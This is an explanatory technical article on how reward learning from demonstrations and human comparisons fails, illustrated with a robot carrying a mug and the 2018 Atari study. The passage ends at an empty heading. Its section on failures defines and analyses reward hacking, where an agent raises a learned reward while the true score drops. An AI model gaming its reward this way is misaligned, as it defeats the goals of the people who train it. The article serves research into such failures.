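# Failures of reward learning from demonstrations and comparisons in games and robotics

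## How does a machine learn a reward from demonstrations and comparisons together?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers from human behaviour what people want it to do, instead of being given the goal as a formula. It builds on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. Reinforcement learning works where somebody can write down how to calculate the score, as in a video game, and much less well elsewhere. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to express either goal as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted.

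People commonly supply evidence about a goal through demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a recording of a person, or a program standing in for one, performing the task. A comparison is a judgment that one of two behaviours is better or that they are equal. Some systems use both, in the hope that each will make up for what the other lacks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined them for video games, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) did so for robots with a method named DemPref. The combination has also failed in documented ways.

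### A robot and a mug

A robot arm has to carry a full mug of coffee from a kitchen counter to a desk. The agent is the program that controls the arm. Several times a second, it receives an observation (a camera image and the angles of the joints) and picks an action (a small movement of the motors). Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from lifting the mug to setting it down, and a clip is a short stretch of a trajectory, typically a second or two long. The reward is a number for each step, for example slightly above zero for progress toward the desk and far below zero for spilling coffee on the floor. The total reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase this total.

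In reward learning, the agent's rewards come from a reward model, a function fitted to human feedback that scores states or behaviours. The agent learns to maximise these scores. To test the result, researchers use a true score that the agent does not see, which is either the points in a game or a reward they set by hand. They can also use the true score to build a simulated teacher, a program that answers comparisons or produces demonstrations based on that score. This lets them run thousands of comparisons without paying people to answer them.

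### What each source lacks

A demonstration of the mug task shows the route, speed and tilt of the hand. The simplest way to use it is imitation, which trains the policy to do what the person did in the same situation. A policy that copies well performs about as well as the person but, as Ibarz and colleagues point out, cannot significantly exceed that level. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be close to the best available, then trains the agent on that reward. The demonstrator's limits can still affect the agent, because the inferred reward will favour clumsiness unless the method allows for error.

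Bıyık and colleagues note that robot arms with many joints are hard to operate by hand, and that people's habits and biases pull their demonstrations away from what they want. For example, some people are consistently cautious or consistently bold in risky situations, even when that is not the best course. People also can't demonstrate every situation. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has learned to merge from a few demonstrations and then meets an aggressive driver, where following the demonstrations closely leads to an accident.

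Comparing clips takes less skill than demonstrating a task. A person who can't control a robot arm can still see which of two clips is better, and Christiano and colleagues designed their method for such tasks. But a comparison provides less information than a demonstration. It conveys at most one bit, and only if both choices were equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes. Identifying the right reward among 1,000 candidates would take about ten perfectly chosen comparisons, all answered correctly (2 to the power 10 is 1,024). In practice, it takes many more. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour.

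Comparisons are also limited to what the agent happens to do. If an untrained robot arm just twitches above the counter, people can only compare clips of twitching, and their choices give no information about the desk.

### From choices to numbers

Turning "this clip is better" into a number takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952: the odds of preferring one clip to another grow exponentially with the difference in their total reward. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to the steps of clip A. Then

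P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose the mug stays level in clip A, which has a total of 3, and tilts in clip B, which has a total of 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39), or about 0.73. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because only the difference between them matters. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

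To fit the reward model, researchers minimise a cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions match the answers:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) · ln P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) · ln P(B preferred to A) ]

The sum runs over all the pairs people have judged. The label μ is 1 for the clip the person preferred and 0 for the other, or one half for each in a tie. The pair above adds 0.31 to the loss if the person preferred the level mug. If the person preferred the tilting one, it adds 1.31, and training adjusts the two totals to reduce that figure. Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. In the mug example, this lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71, and the prediction cannot exceed 0.95 however large the gap in reward.

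Demonstrations need a model of choice too. The common one is the Boltzmann-rational model, under which people choose behaviour with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a demonstrated trajectory D in this form:

P(D) = exp(β · R(D)) / Σ exp(β · R(T))

The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory T that the person could have produced, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably a person's choices follow their reward. Say the person could move the mug in only three ways, with total rewards of 3, 2 and 0. They would demonstrate the best way 71% of the time with β at 1, 99% with β at 5, and 38% with β at 0.1, which is only slightly more often than if they chose at random (33%). A learner that sets β too high for a clumsy demonstrator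 will therefore mistake the person's errors for preferences.

Jeon and colleagues observe that a comparison, like a demonstration, is a choice from a set of options, in this case two clips. The learner knows both clips, but it has to guess what options a person giving a demonstration had. If it assumes the person could have moved the arm smoothly when the joystick did not allow it, it will infer the wrong reward. Summing over all the options behind a demonstration also takes a lot of computation. An arm with five possible actions at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion possible action sequences, so in practice methods approximate the sum or avoid it.

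### Four ways to join the sources

Most often, researchers have the agent imitate first and then optimise a reward learned from comparisons. The agent copies the demonstrations until it does something recognisable. People then compare clips of its behaviour, a reward model is fitted to their answers, and reinforcement learning improves the policy against that model, usually while more comparisons come in. In principle, the comparisons can take the agent beyond the demonstrator's performance. The Atari version also kept the demonstrations in use throughout training with an imitation loss, a training term that pushes the agent to value the demonstrator's action above every other action by a set margin. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, still described demonstrations followed by comparisons as the standard approach, but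 criticised it because whatever appears only in the demonstrations may be lost in the later stage or never be used at all.

DemPref turns the demonstrations into a prior, meaning a starting belief about which reward is right, and then updates it with comparisons. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, so that learning the reward comes down to learning the weights w:

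starting belief in w ∝ exp(β · R(demonstrations, given w)) · P(w)

new belief in w ∝ P(answer, given the question and w) · old belief in w

Here ∝ means "in proportion to", and P(w) is whatever the robot assumed before seeing anything. (The starting belief leaves out the normalising sum, although that sum also depends on w. It is a simplification of the Boltzmann-rational model.)

A prior learned from demonstrations can take several comparisons to overturn. Suppose the owner of the mug wants it moved either slowly or quickly, and a slow demonstration favours "slowly" by four to one. The owner then compares pairs of clips and picks the faster each time, an answer with probability 0.73 if speed is better and 0.27 if it is not. The first answer lowers the belief in "slowly" from 80% to 60%, and the second lowers it to 35%. With three slow demonstrations, counted as independent, the starting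 odds are 64 to one, and it takes five such answers to reverse them. If the demonstrations were slow only because the joystick was awkward, all five answers are spent correcting an error that the demonstrations introduced.

A method can also convert demonstrations into comparisons. Automatic labels are comparisons generated without a person, by declaring demonstration clips better than the agent's clips. The reward model then trains on one set of pairs and needs no separate model of the demonstrator. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) summarises the assumption that human trajectories are always preferable to the agent's, which is plausible early in training but doubtful once the agent has become good. It can fail for single clips even early on, since a skilled demonstrator may spend two seconds doing nothing useful. These errors differ from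 the mistakes a person makes when judging clips. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which also treats demonstrations as a kind of comparison, simulates a poor demonstrator by disturbing the observations and actions rather than flipping labels at random, on the grounds that people who demonstrate badly choose worse actions. If a person has ranked several demonstrations by quality, a method can also draw its pairs from the ranking. Brown and colleagues credit that approach with good results but note that it discards what the demonstrations imply about all other behaviour.

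The remaining option is to fit one reward to both sources at once. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the learner computes how probable each demonstration and each comparison would be under a candidate reward, multiplies these probabilities, and looks for rewards that make the product large. Each type of feedback has its own β, so the learner can give more weight to a careful judge than to a clumsy demonstrator. The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. Brown and colleagues also fit both sources jointly, but they compare each demonstration with a short list of trajectories the learner has seen instead of with every possible trajectory.

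Given the same models of the person and the same data, fitting demonstrations and comparisons jointly leads to the same final belief as forming a prior from the demonstrations and updating it with the comparisons. The order of collection does affect which questions the robot asks, because a robot that has already seen demonstrations can choose more informative ones. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, if the Boltzmann-rational model holds, collecting demonstrations first is at least as informative as the reverse order. The proof does not apply when the demonstrator does not fit the model.

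### Three kinds of failure

A biased reward ranks behaviours wrongly in a consistent direction. For example, the mug robot's learned reward favours slowness for its own sake, so practising longer will only reinforce the robot's slowness. More feedback helps only if it addresses that error.

Training is unstable when the agent's performance swings or collapses instead of settling. Learned rewards make this more likely because the reward model changes while the agent is training on it, and Christiano and colleagues chose their learning algorithms with that in mind. The scale of the reward can add to the instability. Ibarz and colleagues regard the scale of a reward learned from comparisons as arbitrary, and they rescale the reward at regular intervals because reinforcement learning with neural networks is very sensitive to scale. Scale also matters when there is an imitation loss, since a fixed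 margin in favour of the demonstrator's action is overwhelming when rewards are small and negligible when they are large.

In the third failure, the agent does something that no demonstrator did and no judge endorsed. The reward model's training data covers only some kinds of behaviour. For other kinds the model extrapolates, and an agent seeking high reward tends to find behaviour that the model scores too highly. The main form of this failure is reward hacking, in which the agent's behaviour raises the learned reward while the true score falls or stays low. The risk is greatest with a frozen reward model, which receives no further feedback while the agent trains on it, because nobody can then mark the new behaviour as bad.

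Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but its reward counts only the attic. The robot's reward is then 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the other two rooms, while the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. If the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions that rank policies differently are unhackable only when one of them is constant, so almost any learned reward counts as hackable.

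In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a test that is easier to apply. Hacking has occurred if the learned reward correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, but optimising the learned reward leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible, and the comparison with the base policy distinguishes hacking from merely mediocre performance. For an agent that began by imitating people, the obvious base policy is the one it had before reinforcement learning started. A drop below that policy's score is stronger evidence of hacking than a score that simply stays low.

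### Disagreement, weakness and gaps

A combination sometimes fails because the sources contradict each other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who tells her robot that she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say "toast" to impress her friends, or she may mean it and give in to temptation. Either way, a method that trusts one source completely has a good chance of placing high confidence in the wrong reward. Multiplying the probabilities, as in the joint fit, does not solve the problem. Every candidate reward makes one of the two sources very improbable, so the product is tiny everywhere and the result after normalising is likely to be meaningless.

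Their other example shows how averaging conflicting sources can lead to a choice that neither supports. An assistant is choosing among four flights for Alice: $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant records as a penalty of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest the opposite, 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The $9 flight is best under the first set of weights and the $1 flight is best under the second, but the $2 flight is best under their average. That might be a sensible compromise or a flight she would never take. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the assistant keep considering the whole range of weights and ask her.

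Demonstrations and comparisons can conflict in the same way. Bıyık and colleagues cite research from 2017 suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Better driving lessons would not remove that conflict, because people already drive the way they intend to and want the car to drive differently.

A weak source has the right preferences but shows them poorly. The person who jerks the mug along with a bad joystick wants what everyone else wants, and the conflict between that person's demonstrations and comparisons would shrink with practice or a better joystick. An incomplete source contains no error, but it leaves out situations that matter. If every demonstration took place on an empty desk, rewards that depend on laptops and rewards that do not will fit equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward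 Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats this problem formally. Two different rewards can lead to the same expert behaviour, or to the same preferences between trajectories, and then no amount of that kind of data will separate them. The ambiguity does no harm as long as every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy, but once there is a laptop on the desk, those rewards can lead to different policies.

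One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the conflict would remain if the demonstrator had perfect skill and the judge had unlimited time and no lapses. If so, it is a disagreement about the goal; otherwise, it came from limited skill, time or attention, or from a gap in the data. This test can fail in practice because a learner with the wrong β, or the wrong set of alternatives, will mistake a clumsy demonstration for a firm preference and infer a contradiction where the person has none. The true score can also mislead, because a judge who dislikes something the game does not penalise disagrees with the score but may agree fully with the demonstrator.

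## When did demonstrations hold an Atari agent back?

Ibarz and colleagues found in 2018 that demonstrations could make an Atari agent worse. In the racing game Enduro, agents that learned from comparisons alone drove better than agents that had also seen a skilled player's demonstrations. In Breakout, labels derived from the demonstrations lowered the score. The researchers reported their settings and failed ideas in enough detail to trace most of the causes.

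### Nine games with the score hidden

Six of the nine games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest) came from earlier work on learning to play Atari from comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are very hard for agents to play well without demonstrations. An expert game tester provided the demonstrations, playing each game three to nine times.

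The agent saw the screen in greyscale and chose one of 18 joystick actions about 15 times a second. A black patch covered the score so that the agent could not read its reward off the screen, and the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended. The researchers once accidentally covered the score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own frames, and the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

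Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had introduced the learning algorithm, DQfD, for agents that receive the true score. It estimates a Q-value for every action: Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, with each step of delay reducing a reward's weight by 1%. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Ibarz and colleagues kept the algorithm and replaced the true score with a reward model. Training went as follows:

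1. The agent trains on the demonstrations alone, which teaches it to imitate the tester.
2. The agent plays, and a program draws 500 pairs of clips at random from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. An annotator picks the better clip, calls a tie, or rejects the pair as impossible to compare.
3. In some runs, a program adds 1,000 automatic labels by pairing each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations.
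4. The reward model trains on all these labels. The agent then trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the model.
5. The agent plays for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The annotator judges new pairs of clips from that play, and the reward model trains on every label so far. This cycle repeats 500 times, for 50 million steps in total.

The runs with the most labels used 6,800 from the annotator, and others used a half, a quarter or a sixth of that. A person would take about nine hours to provide 6,800 labels at the study's assumed rate of 750 an hour. Those labels cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience.

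In most runs, a simulated teacher compared the clips and preferred the one with more points. Each setting had three runs. Contractors with no background in reinforcement learning also judged clips, for the full and half schedules. The cases in this section come from runs with the simulated teacher, so careless judging cannot explain them.

The study compared four kinds of agent: imitation only, comparisons only, both sources, and both sources with automatic labels. Ibarz and colleagues are inconsistent about how often combining the sources beat imitation alone. Their abstract reports a win in seven of the nine games, but their results section reports one in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight. In the discussion, they give the figure of seven for runs with about 1,000 comparisons, the smallest amount of feedback, so the abstract's figure may come from those runs.

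### The scores

The table lists average scores for all nine games. The agents in the third and fourth columns learned their reward from 6,800 labels. The last two columns show agents that Hester and colleagues trained directly on the game's points, with and without the same tester's demonstrations.

| Game | Tester | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score | True score only |
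|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 5,400 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 | 275 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 2,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not given | 35,000 | 106,000 | 22,300 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | not given | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 | 17 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | not given | 52,000 | 42,500 | 154 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 20,700 |
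| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 | 1,860 |

The gap in scores between agents trained on learned rewards and agents trained on the true score is smaller than it looks. Hester and colleagues report DQfD's score over the best stretch of 3 million steps in each run, whereas the learned-reward agents' scores come from the end of training. Agents trained on the true score also received it at every step. Ibarz and colleagues expect that DQfD would do very poorly if it received the true score on only 1% of steps.

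The scores are also noisy. Agents without demonstrations scored higher with 3,400 labels (4,000 in Beamrider and 7,800 in Q*bert) than with 6,800, although the extra labels should only have helped.

A demonstrator's limits matter most when the agent can outperform the demonstrator. The combined agent beat the tester's average in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Pong is little help in judging the effect of demonstrations, since agents with and without them both reached 19 out of a possible 21. Both learned-reward agents did badly in Seaquest, but that game has a separate problem connected with the missing end-of-game signal. The remaining games are Enduro and Breakout, where the demonstrations harmed the agent in different ways.

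### How imitation can oppose the reward

DQfD includes an imitation loss for every demonstrated situation s in which the tester took action a_E:

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

The term l is zero for the tester's action and a fixed margin for every other action. The loss is therefore zero only when the Q-value of the tester's action exceeds all the others by at least the margin. Until then, training raises that Q-value and lowers the highest Q-value among the other actions.

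Hester and colleagues had good reason to use the imitation loss, because a demonstration shows one action in each situation and provides no information about the other 17. The Q-values of those other actions start out arbitrary, and without the imitation loss, an agent trained on the demonstrations would update toward whichever value happened to be highest. When they removed the loss in Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

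The full training objective combines three terms:

J = J_Q + λ₂ · J_E + λ₃ · J_L2

J_Q is the ordinary Q-learning loss, which pulls each Q-value toward the reward that follows. J_L2 keeps the neural network's weights small. Ibarz and colleagues set λ₂, the weight of the imitation loss J_E, to 1. J_E does not depend on the reward, so when the reward model favours an action the tester did not take, J_Q and J_E push the same Q-values in opposite directions.

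With the study's settings, imitation easily outweighs the learned reward. The imitation margin is 1, while the rescaled reward has a per-step standard deviation of only 0.05. Suppose the tester braked before a bend in Enduro, but the total future reward under the reward model is 2.0 for braking and 2.3 for accelerating. The difference of 0.3 is six times the per-step standard deviation. The imitation loss is still (2.3 + 1) − 2.0 = 1.3, and it reaches zero only when braking's Q-value is at least 1 higher than accelerating's.

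To see where training settles, treat the two Q-values as free numbers and count the ordinary loss as the squared distance from 2.0 and 2.3:

total loss = (Q_brake − 2.0)² + (Q_accelerate − 2.3)² + (Q_accelerate + 1 − Q_brake)

The total is smallest when Q_brake is 2.5 and Q_accelerate is 1.8. This reverses the order of the two values, so the agent brakes. In this simplified case, the agent would accelerate only if accelerating were worth at least 1 more than braking. That is like gaining an extra 0.05 of reward on each of the next 22 steps, about a second and a half of play.

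When a real network adjusts Q-values in one situation, the values in similar-looking situations change too, which can spread the tester's habits beyond the demonstrations. The demonstrations also stay in the agent's memory permanently, whereas new experience overwrites the agent's own steps once the memory holds a million of them. A bonus makes the algorithm replay demonstrated steps more often.

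The balance between reward and margin was different in the original DQfD. Hester and colleagues compressed game scores with a logarithm, which made a single point a reward of 0.69. Their margin was 0.8, so one extra point nearly cancelled it. A learned reward has no unit equivalent to a game point, and Ibarz and colleagues chose the spread of 0.05 by trial.

This choice probably affects games with steady rewards the most. If one step in 100 earns all the reward, a spread of 0.05 makes that step worth about 0.5, which is at least comparable to the margin. Enduro awards points continuously, so no single step earns such a large reward.

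### Enduro

Points in Enduro accumulate in proportion to the car's speed, and a crash slows the car. The tester averaged 641 over five games, with a best of 803. Agents that learned from comparisons alone reached about 1,600 with 6,800 comparisons and 1,400 with half as many. The agent that had the demonstrations, the automatic labels and all 6,800 comparisons reached only about 1,200. Ibarz and colleagues attributed this to the tester's relatively poor driving. They also found that further comparisons raised the score only in runs without demonstrations.

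The agent scored 1,200, nearly twice the tester's 641, so the tester's level was not a hard ceiling. The demonstrations seem to have held the agent back even though it had already outperformed the tester.

The reward model does not seem to have been the cause. In Enduro its predictions followed the game score closely, especially when Ibarz and colleagues added them up over 1,000 steps. Demonstrations also hurt agents trained on the true score, lowering their results by 12%, from about 2,200 to 1,930, compared with a 25% loss under the learned reward. The larger loss fits the argument about scale, but it could also be chance, since the two studies used different margins and only three or four runs per figure.

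This happened in many games besides Enduro. Hester and colleagues found that the agent without demonstrations finished with the higher score in 22 of 42 games. Many of the gaps were tiny, but in Video Pinball it scored about 101,000, against 19,000 for the agent with demonstrations, and in Gopher 12,000 against 7,800. The demonstrations mainly provided a head start. The agent with them did better over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the agent without them took 83 million steps on average to catch up.

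Poor demonstrations cannot explain all 22 games. In Alien, the tester's worst game scored 9,690, well above the 6,197 of the agent without demonstrations, and yet the agent that had them managed only 4,738. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may play in a very different way from a trained agent, or use information that the agent does not have. In most games a network trained purely to imitate couldn't even predict all of the tester's actions in the demonstrations it had trained on. An agent in that position may pick up the constraints of a good player's style without the skill. (The two agents also differed in their pretraining and in the penalty on network weights, so the imitation loss may not account for the whole gap.)

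Whether demonstrations hold an agent back also depends on what it can learn without them. Ibarz and colleagues compare their scores with those of Christiano and colleagues, whose agent used a different learning algorithm, A3C. With 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations, the A3C agent scored zero in Enduro, so it would have had something to learn even from a mediocre player.

### Automatic labels in Breakout

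In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The best strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball gets behind it and removes many bricks before coming back. The tester never did this and averaged 38 points.

In most games the automatic labels made no significant difference, and in the three games chosen for their difficulty they helped. Ibarz and colleagues found that the labels hurt performance only in Breakout, which they attribute to the low quality of the demonstrations. The demonstrations harmed the agent through the reward model, because the labels change what the agent is trying to maximise.

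Most of the labels were probably correct when the program created them. Hester and colleagues report that an agent trained only by imitation scored 3.5 in Breakout, so the tester's clips would usually have been better than the agent's first attempts. The labels more likely cause trouble later, because they train the reward model to give high scores to screens that look like the tester's, and a wall with a tunnel through it doesn't look like any of those. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

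The automatic labels also remain in the training data. They make up two thirds of the reward model's first 1,500 labels and still 13% of the final 7,800. The simulated teacher prefers clips with more points, so it can correct the error, but only if the agent starts to tunnel. Breakout scores varied widely between runs depending on whether the agent did so.

The evidence for harm comes from the study's direct comparison of runs with and without automatic labels, in the noisiest of the nine games. The size of the harm can't be determined from the table, which gives 85 for an agent that had both demonstrations and automatic labels and 100 for an agent that had neither. The second agent scored just 40 with half as many comparisons.

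A 2025 method by Brown and colleagues relies on a stronger version of the same assumption. It treats a good demonstration as better than anything the agent does at any point in training, whereas Ibarz and colleagues compared demonstrations only with the agent's first attempts. Once the agent outperforms its demonstrator, the reward model is trained on false comparisons. The experiments by Brown and colleagues did little to test the stronger assumption, because their demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward.

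### Phasing out the imitation loss

Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually removing the imitation loss, which should help if imitation holds an agent back only after it has learned the basics. Scores rose in Enduro, as they had hoped, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye as the loss was reduced. They list the experiment among their unsuccessful ideas and give no figures for it.

The improvement in Enduro is the best evidence that the imitation loss caused the problem there, since the experiment targeted that loss directly. In the other two games, early imitation was not enough. An agent trained on the true score without demonstrations earned almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 points in Private Eye, so an agent that drifted from the tester's route had little chance of finding it again. Similarly, Hester and colleagues found that in the most difficult games their algorithm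 returned to the demonstrations more often as training went on, because the demonstrations became useful again each time the agent reached a new screen.

A fixed timetable therefore can't suit both kinds of game. A researcher could set a timetable for each game, but only after finding out whether the agent had overtaken the tester, and a real application has no score to check. The annotator could help by comparing the agent's latest clips with the tester's, whereas automatic labels are based on the assumption that the tester's clips are better.

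### Later attempts to remove the ceiling

The compromise between imitation and reward is still a problem. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows it in a toy task where the agent picks a point on a plane. The best choice is (0, 0), and value falls with the squared distance from it. The demonstrated choices cluster around (2, 2). With each of three common imitation losses, the agent settled somewhere between the two. If the imitation loss were a squared distance with the same weight as the reward, the agent would stop at (1, 1). The value there is −2, compared with −8 at the centre of the demonstrations and 0 at the best point, so the agent would do better than its demonstrator but worse than it could, as in Enduro.

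One remedy is to imitate only when the demonstrator's action appears better. A Q-filter switches the imitation loss off whenever the agent's own action has a higher Q-value than the demonstrator's. In the example of the bend, accelerating is worth 2.3 and braking 2.0, so the filter would let the agent accelerate. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies such a filter to the margin loss that DQfD uses. It also reduces the share of demonstrations in the training data from 60% to zero over the first 1,000 episodes.

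Q-values are unreliable early in training, however, and a filter that flips between on and off can make learning unstable. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, weight imitation by the probability that the demonstrated action is better. They estimate each Q-value with several networks and use the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty:

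weight = Φ[(mean Q of demonstrated action − mean Q of agent's action) / √(sum of the two variances)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the networks' estimates for braking and accelerating each have a standard deviation of 0.3, the weight is 0.24 and some imitation continues. If both standard deviations fall to 0.1, the weight drops to 0.02. Zhu and colleagues tested this approach on eight robotics tasks in which the agent received the true task reward. In a block-stacking task, it succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 6.4% for an existing method after the same amount of practice.

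Che, Zhu and colleagues (2022) had earlier applied the same idea to Atari in *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations*. Their method reduced the demonstrator's influence on an action as the agent became more certain of the action's value. They first tested it on a chain of 50 steps that ended in either a treasure or a bomb, with a demonstrator that always walked to the end. When the end held a bomb, DQfD failed badly, while the new method slowly learned to avoid it. On Atari, the new method averaged 354 in Breakout against 291 for DQfD, but only 3,550 against 4,927 in Ms. Pac-Man. With three runs per game and a standard deviation of 132 in Breakout, these results are suggestive at best. The six games did not include Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and the agents again trained on the true score.

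Training can also phase out demonstrations as the agent improves. In *EaDex* (2026), robot hands relied less on demonstrations as they learned to make stable contact with an object. Their average success rate over nine tasks was 36.5%, compared with 23.5% when the weight on demonstrations stayed fixed. A fixed weight should do the most harm when demonstrations are cheap and noisy, as they were here.

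Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*, dropped the imitation loss. Their agents use demonstrations only to decide which actions to try, by adding random noise that makes demonstrated actions more likely. On seven simulated control tasks, this matched or beat the alternatives. On the door-opening task, an agent with an ordinary imitation loss repeatedly improved and then collapsed to zero. Dong and colleagues still had to remove the guidance eventually, because the noise could pull an agent that had surpassed the demonstrator back toward worse behaviour. On four tasks they turned it off once the agent had succeeded in half of its last ten attempts, and on the other three they faded it out over time.

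*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) acknowledges that its imitation loss occasionally prevents a perfect success rate, but keeps it because agents trained with it still beat the alternatives and move real robots more safely and smoothly. That trade-off is reasonable for a robot arm, which can break things if the agent experiments freely, but it makes less sense in a simulated racing game.

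An agent can also exceed its demonstrator without human comparisons. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combines imitation with a bonus for exploring, and its agents outscored the expert in all six Atari games tested, by a factor of 5.33 on average. In many Atari games, exploring also raises the score. Where it doesn't, comparisons would still be necessary, because an exploration bonus contains no information about what a person wants.

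These methods have made the 2018 trade-off less severe for agents with a trustworthy reward, but they have not resolved it for agents that learn their reward from people. Zhu and colleagues, Che and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues all gave their agents the true reward. None of them tested whether a single rule could let an agent depart from the demonstrations in Enduro and still keep it on the tester's route in Montezuma's Revenge.

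A learned reward would also make such a rule riskier. A Q-filter relies on Q-values, which in the Atari study came from the reward model. If that model gives too much reward to some useless behaviour, the agent's actions will have higher Q-values than the tester's, and the filter will switch imitation off just when the demonstrations could have kept the agent away from that behaviour.

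## When did comparisons spoil what demonstrations had taught?

In Private Eye, a detective game, agents that only imitated the tester played better than agents that also learned from comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues describe the comparisons as seriously damaging in this game, although the simulated teacher that provided them makes no mistakes. In three other games, agents trained on human judgments did clearly worse than agents trained on simulated ones, partly because the annotators cared about things the score does not count.

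### Private Eye

Ibarz and colleagues note that imitation is hard to beat in Private Eye, even for an agent that receives the true score. The tester scored between 70,375 and 74,456 in each of five games. Agents that had comparisons but no demonstrations made no progress.

Points are rare in Private Eye, so two clips of less than two seconds each usually contain none, and the simulated teacher rates them equal. If one clip in 50 contained points, 96% of pairs (0.98 × 0.98) would contain none, so about 480 of the first 500 answers would be ties and only about 20 would be preferences.

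A tie still carries some information, because it trains the reward model to give both clips the same total reward. Christiano and colleagues found ties useful as long as they were not too common. But when nearly every answer is a tie, the reward model fits best by giving every screen almost the same reward. In Private Eye, the reward model did fit its labels, but the labels contained very little information. Its loss stayed close to the lowest possible value, given that each tie adds at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

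This explains why comparisons did not help, but not why the agent got worse, since a flat reward should do no harm to an agent that already imitates well. Ibarz and colleagues do not explain the decline. One likely cause is the rescaling of the reward, which stretches the model's output to a standard deviation of 0.05 however little information the labels contain. Stretching an almost flat output magnifies chance differences between screens. Suppose one screen scores 0.05 more than the others. Rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, so staying on that screen forever is worth an extra 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. The imitation margin is only 1, and it applies only in situations that the tester demonstrated. Later ties would pull that screen's reward back toward the rest, but the next rescaling would magnify whatever differences remained.

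Automatic labels reversed the damage. Agents that had them even outscored agents that learned from the demonstrations and the true score. Every automatic label records a preference, so in the example above, adding 1,000 of them would raise the informative labels from 20 out of 500 to 1,020 out of 1,500. The automatic labels also cover the tester's whole route, so the reward model learns to score screens from that route highly, which guides the agent between rare rewards.

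The assumption behind automatic labels held up in Private Eye, unlike in Breakout, because the agent never caught up with the tester.

### Contractors as judges

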